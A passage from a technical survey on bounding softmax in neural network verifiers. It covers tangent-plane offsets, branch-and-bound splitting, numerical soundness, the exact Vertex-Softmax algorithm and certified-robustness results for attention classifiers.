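On the box where GaLileo's lower plane failed, p_1 depends only on the difference x_1 − x_2, which runs from 0 to 2. With slopes of 0.231 for x_1 and −0.231 for x_2, p_1 − a·x is concave in that difference, so its minimum is at an endpoint. The minimum is 0.419, where the difference is 2. Replacing the offset 0.5 with 0.419 makes the plane a sound lower bound.

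The same principle tightens tangent planes. The tangent to U^LSE in the example has slopes 0.224, −0.112 and −0.112 and never touches softmax. Keeping those slopes and using the smallest sound offset lowers the plane by 0.042, from 0.622 to 0.580 at the midpoint, close to the true value of 0.576. The tangent to L^LSE can rise by 0.031, from 0.511 to 0.542.

Finding the exact offset is a small optimisation problem of its own, and the two sides are not equally hard. For the upper plane, suppose that the slopes add up to zero, as those of U^LSE do, and write α_j = −a_j for j ≥ 2. The offset is then the maximum of

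1/(1 + Σ_{j≥2} e^{x̃_j}) + Σ_{j≥2} α_j·x̃_j

over the box of score differences. If the sum of exponentials is fixed, the first term is fixed too, and the second is largest when each e^{x̃_j} equals τ·α_j, cut off at the ends of its interval, for one common number τ. The verifier then has to search over τ alone, however many scores there are. In the example the maximum is 0.356, where both differences are −1.36.

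For the lower plane, the same reasoning shows that the minimum occurs with all the differences, except at most one, at the ends of their intervals. The verifier has to choose an end for each difference. With 20 scores there can be about half a million combinations, but far fewer if many scores share the same interval and slope.

A local search or a sample of points can miss the true minimum and return an offset that is too high, which makes the plane unsound. A verifier that cannot find the exact offset can instead use the tangent's offset, which is always valid.

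The table lists the planes for the worked example. "Best offset" means a plane with the same slopes as the LSE tangent on that side and the tightest sound offset.

| Plane | (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: L^lin | 0.731 | 0.443 | 0.155 |
| Lower: tangent to L^ER | 0.658 | 0.468 | 0.279 |
| Lower: tangent to L^LSE | 0.730 | 0.511 | 0.291 |
| Lower: GaLileo | 0.734 | 0.533 | 0.333 |
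| Lower: best offset | 0.761 | 0.542 | 0.322 |
| True p_1 | 0.787 | 0.576 | 0.333 |
| Upper: best offset | 0.804 | 0.580 | 0.356 |
| Upper: GaLileo | 0.787 | 0.619 | 0.452 |
| Upper: tangent to U^LSE | 0.846 | 0.622 | 0.398 |
| Upper: tangent to U^ER | 0.858 | 0.665 | 0.472 |
| Upper: U^lin | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.509 |

Because the probabilities sum to one, p_1 = 1 − p_2 − p_3, so subtracting the lower planes of p_2 and p_3 from 1 gives another upper plane for p_1. If those lower planes are tangents to L^LSE, the upper plane is 0.624 at the midpoint, no better than the tangent to U^LSE, but 0.838 at the first corner, slightly better than 0.846. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) also uses the sum-to-one constraint to refine softmax planes, in a verifier for networks that read text in photographs.

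### Slopes chosen for the property

The bound with the smallest mean gap does not necessarily give the best robustness proof because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the proof's success depends on the bound's error at the worst-case input. They made this argument for the products inside attention, and it applies unchanged to softmax.

The true minimum of z = p_1 − x_1/4 on the example box is 0.201, at (1.5, 0.5, 0.5). The midpoint tangent to L^LSE gives only z ≥ 0.155. Moving the tangent point to about (1.06, 0.5, 0.5) makes the plane's slope in x_1 equal to 1/4, which cancels the −x_1/4 term and gives z ≥ 0.177. No tangent to L^LSE can give a better bound, because 0.177 is the minimum of L^LSE − x_1/4 over the box. GaLileo's plane gives z ≥ 0.181.

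A plane with slope 1/4 in x_1, slope 0 in the other scores and the best offset gives exactly 0.201. But that offset is the minimum of p_1 − x_1/4, so computing it means solving the original problem. In a deep network, the verifier would have to solve such a problem for every softmax output and for each quantity it bounds.

Verifiers usually search for good slopes by gradient ascent. α-CROWN gives each relaxation a free parameter, computes the final bound, and adjusts all the parameters together to raise it. Every parameter value gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time, including as soon as it has proved the property. For softmax, the natural choice of parameter is the tangent point.

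Huang and colleagues do this for the products in attention. They write each coordinate of the tangent point as l + (u − l)/(1 + e^{−λ}), so it stays inside its interval for any real λ and starts at the midpoint when λ = 0. They describe the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues as complementary to theirs and leave combining the two to future work.

A weighted average of two sound lower planes is also a sound lower plane, so the weight is a second kind of parameter. For products, Liu and colleagues get such an average by writing the larger of two planes A and B as A + ReLU(B − A) and applying the known linear bounds on ReLU. They choose the slope of the ReLU bound by a fixed rule or with the optimiser Adam. A verifier could mix the tangents to L^LSE and L^LSE*, neither of which is always better, in the same way. Wei and colleagues describe the choice between their planes as an open problem.

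If every output has its own lower and upper tangent point, a softmax over K scores has 2K² coordinates to optimise, and an attention head over 20 words has 16,000. Sharing one lower and one upper tangent point among all the outputs of a softmax reduces this to 800 per head and keeps the fast backward step described above.

### Splitting the box

If the best slopes don't prove the property, the verifier can cut the box into pieces and try to prove it on each piece separately. Cutting x_1 at 1 and using a new midpoint tangent to L^LSE on each half raises the bound on z from 0.155 to 0.174, while cutting x_2 at 0 raises it only to 0.162. A cut in one score tightens the planes for all K outputs, because every output depends on that score.

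*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a general method for such splits. GenBaB keeps a pool of unsolved pieces. In each round it takes out one piece, picks a neuron and a point at which to cut that neuron's interval, and bounds the two new pieces. It discards a new piece if the bound proves the property and otherwise adds it to the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty.

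Earlier methods dealt mostly with ReLU, where the only sensible place to cut is zero. For other functions, GenBaB computes good cutting points in advance. For every pair of interval ends on a fine grid, it finds the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the cut, and stores it in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest pair, or cuts at the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. To choose which neuron to cut, it uses the planes it has already computed to estimate the improvement from each cut.

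A table of this kind needs one axis for each interval endpoint, so a function of one input needs two axes and a softmax over K scores would need 2K. The table is therefore practical for softmax only when applied to the pieces of a decomposition, such as the exponentials and products. A verifier that treats softmax as one function could still split each score's interval at its midpoint, or estimate the gain from several possible splits and keep the best. The number of boxes limits how far this can go, since splitting each of 20 intervals once gives more than a million boxes.

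### Softmax in auto_LiRPA

The documentation of auto_LiRPA, in a copy from July 2026, lists backward and forward propagation, optimised bounds (α-CROWN) and splitting with GenBaB for general nonlinear functions. It does not state which planes the library uses for softmax. The library derives bounds for each node in the computational graph that a PyTorch model defines. A softmax written out as exponentials, a sum and a division therefore gets a separate relaxation at each step, and the repeated linearisation loosens the bounds.

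To use tangent planes, the user can make softmax a single node. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, the user wraps the computation in a PyTorch function that the library can recognise in the graph, writes a class that supplies its bounds, and registers the operator's name with that class. For softmax, the class would return the slopes and offsets of the K lower and K upper planes. The library would not need their derivation, so a mistake like the one in GaLileo's formulas would pass into the final proof.

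### Numerical soundness

The first problem with floating-point arithmetic is overflow. In single precision, e^t exceeds the largest representable number once t is above about 88.7. If x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 100, the second form of softmax computes p_1 as 1/(1 + ∞) = 0. The true value is about 3.7 × 10^{−44}, so 0 is a valid lower bound but not a valid upper bound. The first form is worse when x_1 is large, because it can divide infinity by infinity.

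The usual remedy is to subtract the largest score M from every score before exponentiating, which does not change softmax. The largest exponential is then 1 and the sum lies between 1 and K. The same shift gives LSE(x) = M + log Σ_j e^{x_j − M}. In *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) explain in detail how to compute both functions accurately.

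In a verifier the scores are intervals, so the largest score may vary over the box. Following DeepT, boundlab subtracts the largest score at the centre of the set. Subtracting this constant is exact in real arithmetic, so it adds no relaxation error. After the shift, a score can exceed zero by at most the amount it can rise above its value at the centre.

L^LSE also keeps its value under this shift, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. Evaluating U^LSE requires log p̲_1, which the verifier should compute as −LSE(ũ), because taking the logarithm of a p̲_1 that has rounded to zero gives minus infinity.

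A different failure occurs when a score is unperturbed, because l_j = u_j makes the chord slope 0/0. This always happens for x̃_1, which is always zero, so Wei and colleagues set its term in the sum to 1. In general, the chord's value and slope should both be e^{l_j}, which is the limit of the slope as the interval shrinks. Similarly, β becomes p̲_1 when the two constant bounds coincide.

Very narrow intervals also cause rounding errors. In single precision, the interval from 0 to 5 × 10^{−8} gives e^{u} − e^{l} = 0, so the computed slope is 0 instead of 1. Writing the slope as e^{l}·(e^{w} − 1)/w, where w is the interval's width, avoids this if the program computes e^{w} − 1 with the library function for it, usually called expm1.

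Ordinary rounding can invalidate a tight bound, because the bound touches the function at some points. GaLileo's lower plane, for instance, equals p_1 at a corner, so an error in the last digit can put the computed plane above the true value. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up at each operation.

Slopes need no such care, because any slope is sound with the right offset. The verifier can compute them in ordinary floating point and treat the results as exact numbers. Only the offset needs a rigorous calculation. Suppose that a plane touches a convex lower bound L at c, and that the computed slope a_j differs from the true derivative by at most r_j. The plane

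L(c) + Σ_j a_j·(x_j − c_j) − Σ_j r_j·max(u_j − c_j, c_j − l_j)

is then sound, provided that the program rounds L(c) and the offset downwards. The numbers r_j come from evaluating the gradient once in interval arithmetic. If each slope is accurate to 10^{−7}, there are 20 scores and each can move by 0.5 from c, the correction is 10^{−6}. This is far smaller than the gaps in the table above, so a verifier gives up almost nothing by being rigorous here.

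LeanCert's *Verified Softmax and LogSumExp* gives machine-checked interval bounds for both functions in the proof assistant Lean. It uses the second form of softmax, which keeps every output between 0 and 1, and encloses each exponential in an interval from a Taylor expansion. Its softmax bounds are constants, so a verifier that propagates planes would still need separate proofs of its slopes and offsets. The interval ends l_j and u_j also need outward rounding, because each plane is sound only on the box for which the verifier computed it.

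## Exact bounds on a weighted sum of softmax outputs

A verifier that propagates planes first bounds each of the K outputs and then multiplies those bounds by the weights c_1, …, c_K that the later layers attach to them. If it already knows the weights, it can bound the weighted sum

F(x) = c_1·p_1 + … + c_K·p_K

in one step. Over a box of scores, this problem has an exact solution that costs little more than a sort. Rezazadeh and Davoodi call the algorithm Vertex-Softmax. On the example box with c = (1, −1, 0.5), it returns the exact minimum, 0.078, while bounding the three outputs separately gives −0.044.

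### The minimum lies at a corner of the box

Write y_j = e^{x_j}. The box of scores becomes a box for the y_j, with L_j = e^{l_j} ≤ y_j ≤ U_j = e^{u_j}, and corners correspond to corners. The weighted sum becomes a ratio of two linear functions:

F = (c_1·y_1 + … + c_K·y_K) / (y_1 + … + y_K).

Every y_j is positive, so F is an average of the coefficients c_j in which y_j sets the weight of c_j.

Now hold every coordinate fixed except y_i. Let A be the sum of c_j·y_j over the other coordinates and D the sum of the other y_j. Then

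F = (c_i·y_i + A) / (y_i + D), with derivative (c_i·D − A) / (y_i + D)².

The numerator of the derivative does not contain y_i, so its sign is the same along the whole interval. As y_i grows, F therefore only rises, only falls or stays constant, so it reaches its maximum and minimum over the interval at the endpoints.

Starting from any point where F takes its minimum, we can move y_1 to whichever end of its interval gives the smaller F, then do the same for y_2, and so on through y_K. No move raises F, and F cannot fall below its minimum, so the final point is a corner with the same value. By the same argument with −c in place of c, the maximum also lies at a corner.

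Ataei gives the derivative of F with respect to the score x_i as p_i·(c_i − F), so raising a score moves F towards that score's coefficient.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi point out that the corner property is a classical result for ratios of linear functions, citing a 1967 paper by Werner Dinkelbach. The property alone does not give a usable algorithm, because a box of 20 scores has more than a million corners to check.

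### Only K + 1 corners need checking

Let ρ be the minimum of F over the box and y* a point that attains it. For every y in the box,

F(y) − ρ = Σ (c_j − ρ)·y_j / Σ y_j.

The left-hand side is never negative and is zero at y*. Since the denominator is positive, the same is true of the sum Σ (c_j − ρ)·y_j. So y* minimises this sum over the box, and each term can be minimised separately because it depends on only one coordinate. The term (c_j − ρ)·y_j is smallest at y_j = U_j when c_j < ρ and at y_j = L_j when c_j > ρ. When c_j = ρ, the term is zero for every y_j, so we can choose either L_j or U_j.

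If the scores are sorted by increasing coefficient, the weighted sum is smallest at a corner where the first m scores are at their upper ends and the rest are at their lower ends, for some m from 0 to K. The correct m depends on ρ, which is not known in advance, but the sum can be evaluated at all K + 1 of these corners. The smallest result is the exact minimum, because every corner lies in the box and one of them attains the minimum. For 20 scores, this means checking 21 corners.

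The algorithm has five steps.

1. Sort the coefficients in increasing order and reorder the intervals to match.
2. Subtract the largest upper end from every interval end to prevent overflow, then exponentiate to get L_j and U_j.
3. Compute running totals of U_j and c_j·U_j from the left, and of L_j and c_j·L_j from the right.
4. For each m, add the matching totals and divide to get the candidate value.
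5. Return the smallest candidate.

The sort takes time proportional to K log K, and everything else takes time proportional to K. For an upper bound, the verifier runs the algorithm on −c and flips the sign of the result.

Going from m to m + 1 adds weight U − L to the next coefficient, so the new candidate is a weighted average of the old candidate and that coefficient. The candidates therefore fall only while the next coefficient is below the current candidate. All later coefficients are at least as large, so the verifier can stop at the first coefficient that is not below the current candidate.

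### An older form of the same algorithm

Engineers working with fuzzy sets had already met this problem. Each element of a fuzzy set belongs to it to some degree between 0 and 1, and in an interval type-2 fuzzy set each degree is known only to lie in an interval. The centre of such a set is the average of its elements, weighted by their degrees. Finding the smallest possible value of the centre is the same problem, with the elements as the entries of c and the degrees as the exponentials.

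*A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) credits the standard solution to Karnik and Mendel (2001). The version in *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and its solution* (2020) uses upper weights up to a switch point in the sorted list and lower weights after it, which is the threshold pattern above. Rezazadeh and Davoodi present the reduction to K + 1 candidates as part of their contribution, but given this history, only the reduction's use in attention verification is new.

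The fuzzy-set algorithm finds the switch point by starting from a guess for F. It gives upper weights to the coefficients below the guess and lower weights to the rest, computes the new average, and repeats until the weights stop changing. With c = (1, −1, 0.5) and a starting value of 0.470, only −1 lies below the guess, so the algorithm raises x_2 and gets 0.078. Only −1 lies below this new value too, so the algorithm stops.

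*Revisiting Karnik–Mendel Algorithms in the framework of Linear Fractional Programming* (2017) shows that this iteration is an efficient form of Dinkelbach's method, which adapts Newton's root-finding method. A verifier must run it to the end to get a valid lower bound, because each intermediate value is F at some point of the box and may exceed the minimum.

The same linear function gives a quick check of any claimed lower bound ρ. The check sums (c_j − ρ)·U_j over the coefficients below ρ and (c_j − ρ)·L_j over the others, and the bound is sound exactly when the total is not negative. In the example, ρ = 0.033 gives a total of 0.174 and is sound, while ρ = 0.1 gives −0.087 and is not.

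### The worked example

The coefficients c = (1, −1, 0.5) in increasing order are −1 for x_2, 0.5 for x_3 and 1 for x_1. On the example box, y_1 lies between 1.649 and 4.482, and y_2 and y_3 lie between 0.607 and 1.649. Three scores give four candidates.

| m | Scores at their upper end | Corner (x_1, x_2, x_3) | Σ c_j·y_j | Σ y_j | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.345 | 2.862 | 0.470 |
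| 1 | x_2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.303 | 3.904 | 0.078 |
| 2 | x_2, x_3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.824 | 4.946 | 0.167 |
| 3 | all | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3.657 | 7.779 | 0.470 |

The candidates for m = 0 and m = 3 are equal because all three intervals have width 1. Moving every score from its lower to its upper end therefore adds 1 to each, which leaves the softmax outputs unchanged. The minimum is 0.078, where the outputs are (0.422, 0.422, 0.155).

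Bounding each output separately uses the smallest p_1, the largest p_2 and the smallest p_3:

0.333 − 0.422 + 0.5·0.090 = −0.044.

Each of these three values occurs at a different corner, and together they add up to only 0.846. The sum-to-one constraint forces the verifier to place the missing 0.154 somewhere. The output with the smallest coefficient, p_2, is already at its maximum, so the next one, p_3, rises from 0.090 to 0.244. The bound becomes

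0.333 − 0.422 + 0.5·0.244 = 0.033.

The vector (0.333, 0.422, 0.244) is still not a softmax output on this box. The only scores in the box that give p_1 = 0.333 are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which also give p_2 = 0.333.

| Method | Lower bound on p_1 − p_2 + 0.5·p_3 |
|---|---|
| Constant bound for each output | −0.044 |
| Planes tangent to the LSE bounds at the midpoint | 0.020 |
| Constant bounds with the sum-to-one constraint | 0.033 |
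| Curved LSE bounds in a convex solver | 0.076 |
| Vertex-Softmax (exact) | 0.078 |

The curved LSE bounds come close to the exact minimum here, so most of Vertex-Softmax's improvement over the planes comes from avoiding the loss of replacing curves with planes. Vertex-Softmax also needs no convex solver.

The constant bounds for a single output are a special case. With c = (1, 0, 0), the algorithm lowers x_1 and raises the other scores, which gives p̲_1 = 0.333.

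Finding the minimum of F also takes no search when every coefficient is 0 or 1. F then lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it is smallest when the scores with coefficient 1 are at their lower ends and the others are at their upper ends. Such sums arise when a verifier computes a lower bound on the total attention that certain words receive. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute this bound from intervals for the separate weights and the constraint that the weights sum to one. They state that the constraint always improves the bound.

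Bounding each softmax weight separately and requiring the weights to sum to one does not always give the exact bound on a weighted sum. For example, suppose four scores each lie in [−0.5, 0.5], and we want the smallest total weight on two of them. Each weight is at least 0.109, so their total is at least 0.218. The sum constraint does not raise this bound, because the other two weights are each allowed to reach 0.475 and so can make up the remaining 0.782. The exact minimum is 0.269.

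### No tighter bound from the same information

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that, for every c and every box, Vertex-Softmax is optimal among methods whose only inputs are c and the box. A sound lower bound must be at most F(x) for every x in the box, so it cannot exceed the minimum of F, which Vertex-Softmax returns. This result applies to the ER bounds, the LSE bounds and the joint entropy constraint when the box is the only information about the scores.

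A method can do better only if it has more information, such as how the scores depend on the network's input. For example, the quantity z = p_1 − x_1/4 from earlier sections contains a score as well as a softmax output, so Vertex-Softmax can bound only the p_1 part. The verifier has to bound −x_1/4 separately, which gives a lower bound of −0.042 on z. The midpoint tangent to L^LSE keeps the dependence on x_1 and gives 0.155.

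### Using the exact minimum in a CROWN-style verifier

Vertex-Softmax returns a number, but linear bound propagation needs a plane in the scores to continue towards the input. In the previous section's terms, this number is the best offset for a plane whose slopes are all zero. Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore stop the backward pass at the softmax and call this construction Vertex-CROWN.

The margin to bound is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the margin is positive for every other class on the whole input set, the prediction cannot change. Each head of the attention layer has one row of attention scores per query position, and softmax turns each row into weights a_1, …, a_K on the value vectors v_1, …, v_K. The construction below bounds one margin.

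1. An ordinary CROWN pass bounds every attention score, which gives one box per row. A cheaper fallback multiplies the intervals of the query and key coordinates and adds up the products.
2. A backward pass from the margin to the output of the attention layer gives an affine lower bound on the margin in terms of that output.
3. Substituting the definition of attention turns this bound into a weighted sum of the a_j for each row, plus other terms. The coefficient of a_j is a linear function of v_j, so it varies with the input. The verifier replaces it with its smallest possible value, c_j.
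4. Vertex-Softmax computes the exact minimum of Σ c_j·a_j for each row.
5. The verifier adds the row minima to a separate lower bound on the other terms.

Step 3 is sound because the weights a_j are never negative, so lowering their coefficients cannot raise the sum. Step 4 is sound because the true scores always lie in the box.

An image classifier with ten classes has nine margins per image. With four heads and 16 query positions, this gives 576 row problems per image, each solved with one sort and one sweep. Rezazadeh and Davoodi estimate that solving them takes a negligible share of the running time, and that nearly all the time is spent computing the boxes and coefficients.

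The other terms in step 5 include the vector that each position had before the attention layer, which transformers add back to the attention output through a residual connection. Bounding this vector and the attention output separately ignores the link between them, just as it did for z.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore also compute the direct CROWN bound for each margin and keep the larger of the two. The larger bound is sound because both are sound lower bounds on the same margin. Either method can give the tighter bound. On p_1 − p_2 + 0.5·p_3, the exact minimum of 0.078 is tighter than the planes' 0.020, but on z the planes are tighter. The planes in these two comparisons resemble those in current software, since, according to Ataei, auto_LiRPA 0.8.0 bounds softmax as a single operation with the bounds of Wei and colleagues.

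### What the box and the fixed coefficients leave out

Each row problem has an exact solution, but three other losses remain. Rezazadeh and Davoodi name all three, and small examples show how large they are.

The box ignores correlations between scores. In the worked example, the minimum of 0.078 occurs at a corner where x_1 = x_2 = 0.5. If an earlier pass proves that x_2 − x_1 and x_3 − x_1 both stay below −0.3, no input reaches this corner, but Vertex-Softmax still returns 0.078. The theorem also applies to a box of score differences, because subtracting x_1 from every score sets x̃_1 = 0 and leaves the softmax unchanged. With both differences in [−2, −0.3], the algorithm returns 0.174. Without the extra information, the differences lie in [−2, 0] and the algorithm returns 0.032, which is looser than the 0.078 from the original box. A verifier should therefore run the algorithm on both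 the score box and the difference box and keep the larger result.

The verifier can ignore the softmax for some questions, as it can at the end of a classifier. For example, proving that a head attends most to a certain word requires only bounds on score differences. In their work on interpretability, Zhang and colleagues write each difference as a polynomial in the input perturbation before bounding it, so that terms common to both scores cancel.

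Bounding the values separately from the weights can give a looser bound. Suppose one position has score t and value t − 1, with t in [−0.5, 0.5], and a second position has score 0 and value 0. The attention output is σ(t)·(t − 1), where σ is the logistic sigmoid, and its minimum is −0.566, at t = −0.5. Vertex-CROWN multiplies the smallest value, −1.5, by the largest weight, 0.622, and gets a lower bound of −0.934, even though the two occur at different values of t.

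Ataei proves that no method can avoid this loss if it has only the score intervals and the value ranges. A position whose score and value move independently can have the same intervals, and the pessimistic combination occurs there, so a sound bound has to cover both cases.

Ataei also shows how to keep the link when the query is fixed, meaning that the perturbation does not reach the attending position. Each score and each value then depends on only one position's vector, and the argument behind the threshold theorem still works. For a trial λ, the verifier minimises e^{s_j}·(v_j − λ) for each position j, where s_j is the score and v_j is now the value's contribution to the margin, and adds up the minima. The exact minimum of the output is the λ that makes this sum zero.

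In the example, at λ = −0.566 the first position contributes −0.566 and the second contributes 0.566. These sum to zero, so the method returns the true minimum. If the query varies too, all the terms depend on it, so the verifier can no longer minimise them one at a time.

The remaining loss comes from minimising the rows separately. Let one row have scores (t, 0) and another (−t, 0), again with t in [−0.5, 0.5], and let the margin be the sum of the first weight in each row. The margin equals σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 for every t. Each weight alone has a minimum of 0.378, so the separate minima add up to 0.755.

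Exact verification of a whole transformer avoids all these losses. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) achieved it with mixed-integer programming in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, but only for networks that use sparsemax instead of softmax.

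## Measured tightness and its effect on certifying attention networks

Better softmax bounds have sharply raised certified rates for small image classifiers and slightly raised them for text classifiers. The certified rate is the share of test inputs for which the verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. In the most direct test, from 2026, replacing the LSE bounds with the exact minimum over the score box closed 13 to 20 per cent of the gap between the certified bound and the best attack found. The rest of the gap comes from other verification steps, or from attacks that missed the true worst case.

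### Mean gaps on random boxes

Wei and colleagues compared the bounds on random boxes. They drew probability vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, with the mean of one output, μ_max, set higher than the rest. They converted each vector to scores and formed a box by letting every score vary by the same amount in either direction. For each setting they drew 100 boxes and 1,000 points per box, then divided the mean gap of each bound by the mean gap of the constant bound. A ratio of 1 means the bound is no tighter on average than the constant bound.

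Among the upper bounds, U^LSE halved the gap of U^ER, and U^lin could be far worse than a constant. The lower bounds differed less. L^lin improved on the constant, and L^ER was only marginally better than L^lin. When p_1 was one of the small outputs, L^LSE was tighter for spread-out probabilities and L^LSE* for concentrated ones, and the better of the two cut the gap of L^ER by a factor of at least 2.5. When p_1 was the dominant output, L^LSE* equaled L^ER, so the LSE bounds did not improve on L^ER once μ_max passed about 0.9. For K > 2 and a large p_1, L^ER was also tighter than L^LSE in a minority of boxes.

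The order is the same in the worked example. The average of p_1 over the example box is 0.569, and each plane's mean gap is the distance between this average and the plane's value at the midpoint.

| Plane on the example box | Mean gap, lower | Share of the constant's | Mean gap, upper | Share of the constant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.236 | 100% | 0.218 | 100% |
| Linear (L^lin, U^lin) | 0.126 | 53% | 0.186 | 85% |
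| Tangent to ER | 0.101 | 43% | 0.096 | 44% |
| Tangent to LSE | 0.058 | 25% | 0.053 | 24% |
| GaLileo | 0.036 | 15% | 0.050 | 23% |

Since a robustness proof depends on the worst point of the box, certified rates on trained networks are the more relevant test.

### Tangent planes in trained networks

For that test, Wei and colleagues trained three self-attention classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and included adversarially perturbed images in the training. They then verified the first 500 test images with linear bound propagation, changing only the softmax planes and always taking tangents at the midpoint of the box. The table gives certified rates when each pixel may change by up to 5/256 of its range.

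| Network (accuracy) | Linear | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_small (89.2%) | 67.8% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| A_med (98.2%) | 30.0% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| A_big (99.0%) | 13.0% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 41.2% |

Changing only the planes that bound the softmax thus more than doubled the certified rate of A_med and tripled that of A_big. At larger perturbations, certified rates stayed low with all of the planes. At 6/256, the change raised the rate for A_big from 1.6 to 11.6 per cent, so the verifier still left nearly nine in ten images undecided, although the network classifies 99 per cent of clean images correctly.

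Wei and colleagues recommend trying several planes on each input, because the plane that does best on average is not the best in every case. LSE certified 9 cases that LSE* missed and 77 that ER missed. They report that all four methods together certified 2,628 of the 4,500 cases (three networks, three perturbation sizes and 500 images), against 2,572 for LSE* alone. These totals conflict with their percentages, which add up to about 2,837 cases for LSE* alone. The 9 extra cases show that combining methods certifies more than LSE* alone, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

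The gains nearly vanished when the same comparison was repeated on text. It used SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and a transformer with 74 per cent accuracy. The perturbations were applied to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words.

| Perturbation of the embeddings | Linear | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.04 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
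| ±0.10 | 45.0% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| ±0.14 | 31.8% | 33.0% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

The largest gain at any size was 2.2 points, and at the two smallest sizes the choice of softmax bound did not affect the certified rate. LSE was slightly ahead of LSE* here, the reverse of the order on MNIST. This reversal would be expected from the random-box results if attention spreads over many words in the review classifier but concentrates on a few patches in the digit classifiers. Wei and colleagues do not report how concentrated the attention weights were.

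### Certified radii in deeper text classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested GaLileo, which fits a plane to softmax in one step, on deeper networks. Instead of the certified rate, they measured the certified radius, the largest perturbation for which the verifier can prove robustness, and found it by binary search. They perturbed the embedding of one word at a time in 10 correctly classified sentences per network, all shorter than 32 words. The baseline was CROWN-BaF, the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues, which propagates planes backward through most layers but forward through the attention operations. This is faster but looser than going backward throughout.

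The networks had 3 to 12 layers and were trained on two sentiment datasets, SST (film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews). The table lists how many times larger GaLileo's average radius was for four network widths and three perturbation norms (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞).

| Dataset | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.00 to 1.09 | 1.16 to 1.38 | 1.16 to 1.31 |
| Yelp | 1.13 to 1.33 | 1.45 to 2.91 | – |

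Zhang and colleagues give "up to 3.24 times" as their headline result, but the largest ratio among these averages is 2.91, for the widest 6-layer Yelp network, and the typical gain is much smaller. Both verifiers had similar running times, roughly 50 to 75 seconds per word with 12 layers. The caveat from the section on linear bounds also applies to the radii, since the printed offsets can be unsound on some boxes.

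A certified radius in embedding space has limited meaning for text. Liu and colleagues point out that the region around a word's embedding may contain few other real words, so a larger radius may not cover any more word substitutions that a reader would recognise.

Adding layers reduced the certified radii far more than the new planes increased them. On the SST networks of width 128, the ℓ2 radius certified by GaLileo fell from 0.337 at 3 layers to 0.111 at 6 and 0.0047 at 12. The deeper networks may be less robust, which would explain part of this fall, but looser bounds at each layer also widen the boxes at the next.

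Zhang and colleagues also combined their softmax relaxation with zonotopes and compared the result with DeepT, the 2021 zonotope verifier. Together with the results for planes, this allows a rough comparison between the effect of the softmax bounds and the effect of the representation. All the numbers below are ℓ2 radii for Yelp networks of width 128, but the two experiments may have used different test sentences.

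| Layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo planes | DeepT | GaLileo in zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.025 | 0.068 |

At 6 layers, new softmax planes raised the certified radius by 45 per cent, while DeepT, with older softmax bounds, certified a radius about 11 times as large as GaLileo's planes did. DeepT's zonotope tracks which neurons depend on the same input, and on these networks this increased the radius far more than a tighter softmax plane did.

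With zonotopes, the new relaxation gave better results at 3 and 12 layers but worse results at 6 layers for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Zhang and colleagues explain that their lower and upper planes have different slopes, so making them parallel for a zonotope does not guarantee a tighter bound. The zonotope version took about half as long to run as DeepT.

Several words were also perturbed at once, namely those with the smallest individual radii. On the 3-layer SST network of width 128, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.149 for two words and 0.047 for five.

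### Exact softmax bounds on score boxes

In the newest of these comparisons, Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested Vertex-Softmax, the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs over a box. They began with synthetic attention problems that involved no trained network, 600 for each K from 4 to 128, at a perturbation of ±0.02. All methods received the same kind of score boxes. For each method, they measured the gap between the certified lower bound on the margin and the margin under the best attack they found.

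The code of GaLileo is not public, so Rezazadeh and Davoodi wrote their own version and ran it only up to K = 16.

| K | LSE bounds | GaLileo (re-implemented) | Exact minimum | Reduction from LSE to exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.471 | 0.456 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.589 | 0.523 | 0.497 | 16% |
| 16 | 0.632 | 0.553 | 0.521 | 18% |
| 32 | 0.653 | – | 0.532 | 19% |
| 64 | 0.671 | – | 0.541 | 19% |
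| 128 | 0.677 | – | 0.543 | 20% |

In the rows where all three methods ran, fitting planes in one step achieved 71 to 79 per cent of the exact method's improvement over the LSE bounds. The certified rates were too low to distinguish the methods well. At K = 4 the exact method certified 18.0 per cent of the problems and the LSE bounds certified 12.8 per cent, and at K = 32 and above neither certified any.

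The exact method was also the fastest. At K = 128 it took 0.08 seconds for the whole test, compared with 2.0 seconds for the LSE bounds. At K = 16 it took 0.03 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for the re-implemented GaLileo, although the re-implementation's time is weak evidence of the original program's speed.

### Exact softmax bounds in image classifiers

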